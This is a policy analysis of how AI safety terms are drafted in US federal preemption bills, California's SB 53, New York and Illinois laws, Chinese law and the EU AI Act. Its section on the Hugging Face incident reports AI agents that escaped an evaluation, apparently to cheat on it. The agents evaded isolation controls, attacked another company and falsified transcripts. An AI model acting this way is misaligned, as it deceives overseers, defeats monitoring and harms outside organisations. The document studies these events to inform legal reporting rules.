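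A judge who gave weight to the exemption's purpose would hesitate to adopt the readings in the lower rows. Blackburn negotiated the list to save this statute, and a reading that leaves it unprotected makes her amendment nearly pointless. But Cruz negotiated too, and he showed no sign of wanting to exempt laws aimed at AI.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on 30 June, less than a day after it was made. She told Axios that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and joined Cantwell in moving to delete the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cruz also voted for removal, after telling colleagues that President Donald Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

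The deal fits Grundfest and Pritchard's account of unclear compromises, but it collapsed because the groups Blackburn wanted to protect read the text overnight and concluded they had lost. The 99–1 vote is poor evidence about the burden test because the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Conference of State Legislatures opposed any moratorium, whatever it exempted, and even Cruz had little reason to defend what was left after the deal collapsed.

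R Street instead argued that a list of specific exemptions, though it sounds sensible, invites every interest group to demand its own entry until nothing can pass. That is a real drawback of precision, but here the problem came from the general words at the end of the list.

### The proposals of 2026

Congress returned to state AI laws a year later, this time with proposals that combined preemption with federal safety duties.

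| Proposal | What states would lose | Child-safety laws | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn-Cruz text, June 2025 | Most laws that regulate AI | Exempt if they pass the burden test | Five years | Abandoned |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Safe if they govern use and not development | Three years | Discussion draft |
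| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports | Exempt, with no burden test | No expiry date | In House committee as of September 2026 |
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | An unspecified range of state AI laws | Unknown | Unknown | Stalled at the end of September 2026 |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led both House proposals. They released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page draft for comment. They then developed its rules for the most advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

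In the Senate, Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune negotiated over a bill on catastrophic risk. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled. Cruz said that committee work would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Bills not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

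According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risk the same day.

### When safety is weighed against benefits

The words "undue burden" give judges reason to weigh safety against cost. Courts can read such a balance into a statute that seems to lack one, as the Supreme Court did in the 1980 benzene case when it treated "safe" as a limit on regulation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) states its balance explicitly. Licensed outside assessors would examine whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its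 level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each.

This definition differs from ordinary reasonable care. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $100 billion but carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the mitigation is acceptable under the definition. Now suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe, preventing $10 billion of expected loss. A court applying the usual negligence test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it avoids, would expect the developer to adopt the safeguard. The bill's definition, taken literally, would not require it, because the benefits already outweighed the risk.

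With a less useful model, the definition becomes stricter than reasonable care. A second model might offer a $5 billion benefit but carry a 1% chance of the same catastrophe, even after its developer has adopted every known safeguard. The expected loss is $10 billion, more than the benefit, so the mitigation isn't acceptable even though the developer wasn't careless. A safety advocate might cite the definition against releasing this model, while the first developer's lawyers cited it against buying the $1 billion safeguard.

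How the clause is read also depends on who anticipates the benefits. The bill has no method for weighing an expected medical discovery against a chance of mass death, and developers tend to have high hopes for their own products. An under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for the assessments and could supply some of the missing method there. The bill's emergency power, by contrast, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the definition of that phrase doesn't mention benefits.

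The bill also limits the government by making the emergency power the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This gives companies some protection from improvised orders, but it also stops the government from using other powers against such a risk, even if they might protect the public faster.

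Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block some models, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers are taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

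The senators had published no text by mid-September, so how strict the duty would be is guesswork. If the secretary can demand proof before a release, and stop the release if the proof is poor, the secretary would have more power than most safety regulators. But if "reasonable" comes to mean whatever the leading companies already do, the secretary would receive documents describing current practice and have no grounds to ask for more. A coalition letter published on 16 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) seems aimed at that second possibility. Its signatories asked senators to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

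### When a federal minimum becomes a maximum

The federal minimum wage is a floor because states may set a higher one, and many do. If Congress instead makes a federal requirement the only one allowed, it is also a ceiling. A federal AI law of this second kind could raise protection in the many states that have no frontier law and lower it in a state that wants to go further.

Preemption clauses draw this line with words that may be as vague as any safety term. The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the "development" of an AI model, but not generally applicable laws or laws on what happens after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls this far narrower than the 2025 moratorium but warns that many state laws don't separate development from deployment. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute,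 also asked where development ends and deployment begins.

A state law that forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm seems to govern a product in use, and it hardly touches development if a company can comply by adding a filter. But if the company can comply only by retraining the model, it will argue that the state is regulating how it builds models. The state will answer that its law does not "specifically" regulate development, because the text never mentions training. Whether the law counts as regulating development could then change as the technology does, even if the text stays the same.

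The sponsors interpreted "development" broadly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office listing laws that the draft would preempt, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and the watermarking part of the California AI Transparency Act, which AB 853 amended. A system adds a watermark each time someone uses it to generate output, so watermarking isn't obviously part of development, though engineers do have to build the marking function first. The same document called the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized", but Roll Call points out that the draft itself didn't distinguish this from preemption.

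Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft takes the floor set by state laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling". The sponsors see uniformity as the purpose. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Peters contrasts it with a "fifty-state patchwork". Their case is reasonable, though limited. A company that reports the same incident to several states in different formats puts effort into paperwork that could go toward handling the incident. The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to enforce its assessment rules.

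The FRONTIER Act drops the word "development" and lists subjects instead. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The ELVIS Act and the California laws on training data and watermarks would probably survive, since none of them is about catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges progress in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

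The word "new" is ambiguous. It could refer to time, in which case California could keep enforcing obligations it imposed before the federal act. Or it could mean additional to federal law, in which case California could not enforce its older duties where they went further than the federal ones. The sponsors' wish for a single standard favours the second meaning. So does the ban on states' power to "adopt or enforce" such laws, because a ban on future duties alone would have little need for the word "enforce". But a state defending its statute could reasonably argue that the ordinary meaning of "new" refers to time.

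On the second meaning, some developers would no longer have to publish a safety framework. The bill requires one from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. California requires one from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whatever they spend. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would no longer be subject to California's requirement, and it would not meet the bill's spending threshold.

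The incident-reporting provision leaves a wider gap. Its preemption covers incidents involving "an AI model", but the bill's own duties apply only to frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If thieves copied the weights of a model trained with half that many operations, a state could not require the developer to report the theft under a new law written for AI developers, and the federal act would not require it either. A court might avoid this result by pointing to the provision's heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting". The under secretary could not avoid it, because the bill allows that official to raise the computing threshold but not to lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the federal duties to those models.

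### Which kind of safety

In both 2025 and 2026, the exemptions for safety laws named one kind of safety. The Blackburn-Cruz list included child online safety but not catastrophic risk. To be exempt, a state law on models that might help someone build a biological weapon would therefore have had to qualify as generally applicable, and a law written for frontier developers can hardly qualify. A senator who told voters that the text protected safety laws and an advocate worried about catastrophe who replied that it blocked them could both have been honest.

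The FRONTIER Act treats the two kinds even more differently. States would keep full power over laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms from the use of AI, with no burden test, but would lose most of their power to impose duties about catastrophic risk. That division is defensible if Congress is better placed to deal with catastrophes, but the word "safety" still applies to both sets of state powers.

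The two also overlap in some cases. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to report how often they refer users, including adults, to crisis services. A company that built its own model might argue that these referrals are "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and that the state therefore may not require reports of them. The state would probably win, since the bill preserves states' power over how companies deploy AI. But the company could make this argument only because the drafters used the general word "safety" in a provision meant for catastrophes.

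Child safety and catastrophic risk also compete for legislators' time. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child-safety legislation. Presidents can similarly shift the emphasis by redirecting agencies, without changing a statute.

Chinese law has a broader version of this problem because *anquan* means both safety (freedom from accidental harm) and security (protection from attack or subversion). In October 2025, China's legislature added an article on AI to the country's Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and *anquan* supervision. An English translator has to choose between "safety supervision" and "security supervision". The neighbouring words about ethics and risk suggest "safety",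 but *anquan* is also the word translated as "security" in the law's title.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials don't have to choose between them. The national standards committee for cybersecurity used the word in the Chinese titles of both its 2024 "AI Safety Governance Framework" and its standard setting "basic security requirements" for generative AI services. The first risk that standard covers is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, but it also covers discrimination and unreliable answers. A company could therefore do a lot of *anquan* work by filtering political speech, even if this didn't make its model less likely to cause an accident.

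The right action can also depend on which of the two senses is meant. Safety researchers usually want developers to share news of dangerous flaws widely so that others can check their own systems. But China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products, issued in the name of *anquan*, forbid people to share information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The new AI article doesn't settle which approach applies to a flaw in a model. It describes what the state will do and imposes no specific duty on companies, so its practical meaning will come from the regulations and standards that officials write under it.

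## What did bill drafters settle in California's frontier AI law?

The FRONTIER Act would displace parts of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which relied on a vague standard of care. The drafters of SB 53 mostly replaced that standard with numbers, deadlines and a requirement that each large developer follow its own published plan. They also defined "critical safety incident" so narrowly that when AI models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the models' developer may have had no duty to tell the state.

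### SB 1047 and "unreasonable risk"

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training a model and keep the ability to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, with outside auditors checking their work.

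The bill's main duty combined two vague terms. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and they could not release a model that did. The bill was much more precise about critical harm, which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. But it did not say how small the chance of such a harm had to be, so neither a developer nor a court could have learned from the text whether one in ten thousand was too high.

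Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose such a risk. Amendments in August 2024 changed this to "reasonable care", which shifted the test from whether the company could vouch for a result to how it had behaved. The change made it more likely that a careful developer would have complied even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

"Reasonable care" has generations of case law behind it, as supporters could fairly point out, but most of those cases concern drivers, doctors and manufacturers. Judges can estimate the risks in those cases from a long record of accidents, which didn't exist for frontier models. The final bill gave courts some help by listing factors such as the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. Curl's worry about industry practice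 becoming the standard applies to this last factor too.

According to the California Legislature, the bill would also have had the Government Operations Agency issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would also have published guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Companies would have known from the regulations whether the bill applied to them, but they would have had only guidance on how careful they had to be.

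Newsom's veto message of September 2024 mainly criticised the bill's thresholds for size and cost, which were among its most precise terms, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but complained that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Opponents had attacked "unreasonable risk" as unworkable, but the veto is weak evidence that they were right because the message did not dwell on the bill's vague language.

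### A standard that each company writes

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of researchers, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 follows the report's recommendations and contains no general duty of care. It requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights, among other topics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) stressed in its 11 September analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

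Under SB 1047, a judge would have decided whether a developer was careful enough, whereas under SB 53 the judge decides whether the developer followed its own written framework, which is easier if the framework is specific. An investigator can check a promise such as "We will not release the model until two outside teams have tested it," but "We will apply appropriate safeguards" is vaguer than anything in the statute. Since a developer risks a penalty only for breaking promises it has made, it has a reason to make few precise ones. Publication gives it a reason to be more specific, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks and embarrass a company whose plan has little in it. People already disagreed about how to read a framework's wording by early 2026, when critics accused OpenAI of departing from its own framework in releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

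*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, makes a serious case for leaving the content open. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. On this view, the act lets companies design their own safeguards for now because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose enough for the state to check their claims and legislate better later. This reason for open wording is distinct from compromise and haste. The strategy works only if the information reaches the state, so its success depends heavily on which incidents developers must report.

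The drafters settled many other questions with numbers. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These definitions still contain some vague terms. For instance, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and a cyberattack by a model counts towards a catastrophic risk only if it happens with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

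### The September amendments

SB 53 was stricter in July 2025 than when it passed in September. Wiener's amendments were printed on 5 September, the committee held its hearing six days later, and both houses had passed the bill by 13 September. According to the committee's analysis, the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The analysis still lists business groups as opposed, with the caveat that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

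The changes to the definition of a critical safety incident were short but had large effects:

| Type of incident | Draft of July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to model weights, alters them or copies them out without permission | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion | Threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion |
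| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Reportable if it causes "death or bodily injury" |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Models covered | Any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) of a large developer | Frontier models only |

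"Death or bodily injury" is precise for statutory language. A broken finger counts, and the loss of a company's customer database does not. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is vague because the text doesn't specify how large an increase is material or what baseline the developer should measure it from.

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million of another company's property without hurting anyone. Under the enacted text, the developer doesn't have to report this to the state unless the model also deceived the developer, because nobody was injured and the damage is less than $1 billion. The July draft would have required a report because it covered damage to property.

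A smaller edit narrowed the catastrophic category further. The July text counted damage from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted text counts only damage from a "single incident". Under the July text, ten linked break-ins that cost $200 million each would have passed the $1 billion threshold. A developer can now argue that they are ten separate incidents, each below the threshold. The enacted text also excludes falls in share prices, which are often the largest visible loss after a cyberattack.

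Most of these changes don't fit Grundfest and Pritchard's account of compromise through unclear wording, because the opponents won clearly worded concessions. The condition on deception fits better, since it let supporters keep the category while giving opponents language that companies could invoke. The committee's list of amendments doesn't show who proposed that condition.

The amendments also removed a way to update a definition without new legislation. The July text would have let the attorney general change the definition of "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The September text gave the Department of Technology the weaker task of recommending changes to the legislature each year. Those recommendations cover "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports,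 may adopt regulations only to designate certain federal rules. The state therefore wrote a detailed rule for a fast-changing technology and made it hard to revise, since every change to the incident definition takes a new statute.

The September amendments also removed mandatory audits. The committee had added them in July, to begin in 2030 so that an auditing industry had time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether each developer followed its own protocol, the kind of claim outsiders find hardest to verify. Other amendments that month cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made developers' assessments of risks from internal use confidential, though developers would have published them under the July text.

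### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models left their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the models were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reports that roughly 1,200 agents (copies of models working with some independence) were involved, and about 700 took part in the attack. They got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, and some falsified transcripts of their activity.

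An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the European Commission's AI Office, although whether EU law required that report is disputed. California's definition gives a mostly negative answer:

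- **Access to weights:** the known target was Hugging Face's infrastructure, not the weights of a frontier model. Even if the agents had copied such weights, the developer would have had to report it only if somebody died or suffered an injury as a result.
- **Catastrophic harm:** the conduct matches the statute's description closely, since it was a cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control. But no public account suggests casualties or damage anywhere near the threshold.
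- **Loss of control:** OpenAI did lose control of its models, but without a death or a bodily injury this category doesn't apply.
- **Deception:** this is the only category that might have applied, because falsifying a transcript looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring.

LawAI reads "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as requiring harm on the catastrophic scale. This is the more natural reading, because the act defines the risk by the size of the disaster. But one could argue that a risk materialises when the dangerous conduct begins, so that any resulting harm counts, even if it falls below that scale.

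OpenAI would have had two answers on deception. One was that the category excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the incident began in an evaluation. This argument seems weak because "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, and the evaluation tested hacking ability. The attack on Hugging Face also took place outside the test environment.

Its better answer would have been that the deception did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might measure the increase against its own view of the risk before the incident, or against the risk its previous models posed. It could also argue that an intrusion at one company, with no injuries, is weak evidence about the chance of an attack that hurts 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. The state could reply that hundreds of agents jointly evading controls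 and attacking an outside company are about as strong a demonstration as anyone could get without a disaster. The state probably has the better argument, but a developer could disagree in good faith within the 15 days allowed. LawAI calls the test "a judgment a developer cannot make with confidence".

All four categories also require a frontier model, and SB 53 uses a training threshold of 10^26 operations as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. LawAI notes that public information doesn't establish how much computing power OpenAI used to train the internal model. If training took less than 10^26 operations, the incident could count only through the GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

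Narrow wording caused more of this gap than vagueness did. Three categories probably exclude the incident in clear words, so a judge would have little doubt to resolve in the state's favour. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that timely reporting lets the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A court could use that purpose to interpret "materially increased", but not to count an intrusion as a bodily injury. The state's best ground for demanding a report was "materially increased", though the vagueness of that phrase also gave the developer its best excuse for not filing one.

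The July draft would probably have covered the incident. Its deception category had no condition about catastrophic risk, and Hugging Face could have argued that the cost of investigating and repairing the breach was damage to "rights in money or property". Individual models would not have had to meet the training threshold, because the duty covered all of a large developer's foundation models. SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident too. It gave developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls. "Demonstrably" is also vague, but the bill did not require anyone to have been hurt before an event had to be reported.

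Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report in California. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The state's first anonymised summary is due from the start of 2027.

### Repairing the definition

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Monitoring would address a weakness that a broader definition alone would not fix. The 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has little to report. Darren Kimura, chief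 executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals by raising their costs, though he thought the safeguards might still be necessary.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, including a new definition of critical safety incidents. The definition would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. "A range" doesn't specify which incidents count, but the definition would have to cover at least the recently reported ones. An executive order can't amend a statute, so SB 53's definition stayed the same.

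In the order, Newsom also asked about placing outside verifiers in developers' labs and about a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 contained some of these measures, including the kill switch. She attributes the change to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organisations.

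LawAI responded to the order with draft amendments that would require developers to report certain events as soon as they happen, whether or not they cause harm. The list covers unauthorized access to, alteration of or copying of unreleased model weights, models evading their developer's controls, cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, and events that damage or disrupt critical infrastructure. LawAI prefers such events because anyone can observe them, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" depends on the developer's opinion. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training.

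Much of what LawAI proposes would restore provisions that the drafters cut in September 2025. The July draft covered unauthorised access to model weights without requiring an injury, and it applied to all of a large developer's foundation models. LawAI goes further than that draft by asking that the Office of Emergency Services be able to add categories of incident by regulation. The July draft would have let the attorney general change only which developers the act covered. LawAI also wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony, because SB 53 requires an incident report to include little more than the date, a "short and plain" description and the reason the incident qualifies.

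The most likely practical objection is that the state would receive too many reports. LawAI's wording for the second kind of event, "circumvention of its developer's controls", could include an agent that ignores a minor restriction on which files it may open. In a hypothetical case where a developer runs ten million agent sessions a month and one in 100,000 gets around some control, the developer would have to send the state 100 reports a month, most of them about trivial events. Ziosi and colleagues count how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. A severity test would reduce the number of reports, but it would probably bring back words like "serious" or "material".

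LawAI itself accepts some of that vagueness. Its proposal includes "substantial property damage" and a duty to keep "reasonable incident detection procedures". Another clause covers near misses and any other incident that the developer believes bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. LawAI argues that this clause creates little uncertainty because a company knows what it believes. That seems right for a company trying to comply, but an enforcer would have the harder task of proving that the company thought an incident mattered and kept quiet.

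The state published its own report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's proposals, which include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report also recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline safety standards, so officials would have to specify in writing how much safety is enough. That would reverse the central choice of SB 53, which leaves the decision largely to companies, whereas SB 1047 left it to courts.

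Another recommendation would let the state cap AI systems' work on developing their own successors. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, describes this as a standby power for when such work creates a material risk of catastrophe, and quotes the report as advising against an immediate cap. The campaign wants the cap now because it fears the danger will become clear too late. In SB 53's deception category, doubt about what counts as a material risk favours a developer that would rather not report. The same doubt may favour the state in a law that lets it impose a cap, if judges give officials room to decide when the risk is material.

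On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report. He hoped for a special session, which would allow new laws to take effect immediately, but the decision will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised "full incident reporting", but drafters will still have to decide whether that includes cases such as an AI agent opening the wrong file.

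### New York and Illinois

The phrase "unreasonable risk" remained in AI legislation for about a year after SB 1047 failed. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said "would bar model releases that pose certain risks". The ban covered any release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and the rewritten version dropped the ban and adopted most of SB 53's approach. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the act also lost an audit requirement, after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

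"Unreasonable risk" therefore failed twice without reaching a court, so neither its critics nor its supporters can cite evidence from its use, such as a ruling that it was unworkable or a release that it prevented. Both episodes suggest that, at least before the incidents of 2026, governors were less willing to accept a ban on releasing dangerous models than a duty to publish plans.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, before the Hugging Face incident became public. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely mirrors SB 53 and New York's rewritten law. The similarity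 makes compliance easier for developers, but one state's drafting mistakes can also spread to the others.

Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had cut. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that it is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Most of the disclosure and whistleblower rules begin in January 2027. The framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, two years before California's abandoned audits would have started. California has since passed a voluntary version. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a state law of September 2026 lets organisations earn official designation as verifiers of AI safety, but developers don't have to use them.

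An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer follows its own framework. If the developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor may have nothing definite to test, and a weak framework could pass every year. Auditors might press developers for promises they can check, although the developers will be paying them. In his September order, Newsom raised the stronger possibility of requiring developers' frameworks to meet standards that a verification organisation had found "adequate". Private verifiers would then decide what "adequate" means, unless the legislature or an agency defined it first.

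## Who decides what the EU AI Act's safety terms mean?

The European Union already lets people outside its legislature specify what counts as adequate safety. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", give those models "adequate" cybersecurity and report "serious incidents". The act defines some of these terms, but its definitions leave much room for interpretation. The European Commission publishes guidelines on the terms, independent experts have drafted a Code of Practice, standards bodies write technical specifications, and the EU courts have the final say.

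In 2026 OpenAI reported one incident involving its agents to the Commission but filed no formal report on another. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends largely on which of these texts a judge would follow.

### Which texts bind whom

| Text | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Everyone within its scope |
| Delegated act, such as a change to a computing threshold | Commission, using a power in the act | Everyone within its scope, unless a court annuls it |
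| Guidelines | Commission | No provider or court, though the Commission needs a good reason to depart from them |
| Code of Practice | Independent chairs, after comments from companies and others | No court; signatories undertake to follow it |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody has to use it, but a company that does gains a legal presumption in its favour |
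| Judgment interpreting the act | Court of Justice of the European Union | Courts and authorities throughout the EU |

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the act. The guidelines set out the interpretation the Commission will use when enforcing it. A provider may follow a different interpretation, but it should expect to defend it in court.

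The Code is voluntary, but signing it has advantages. When the Commission supervises signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign have to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information.

Following the Code isn't a complete defence either. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act. A signatory could therefore keep all its commitments and still lose in court. A company could also win without having signed.

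Harmonised standards offer companies more protection. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, unless an authority shows otherwise. The Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until such standards exist for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

### "Appropriate", "state of the art" and "systemic risk"

The Code uses "appropriate" throughout, for safety measures, staffing and even the number of risk scenarios a company studies. Its glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but those terms are also vague. Under a stricter recital, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with something less advanced. The glossary also ranks the state of the art above "best practice",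 which it defines as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as best.

Suppose most leading developers test for dangerous biological knowledge with an automated quiz, and one research group then shows that a month of expert testing finds twice as many dangerous capabilities. The quiz would remain best practice as long as the industry accepted it, but the Code would often require signatories to use the expert testing. On paper, this requirement avoids the problem Curl saw in letting industry practice set the standard.

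The act doesn't rank the two terms this way. For high-risk systems it refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and for the most powerful models it requires "standardised" evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art. A method that one group has only just published is neither generally acknowledged nor standardised. A provider could use this wording to argue that the Code requires more than the law.

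The act combines a vague definition of "systemic risk" with a numerical threshold. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and must have a significant impact on the EU market. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

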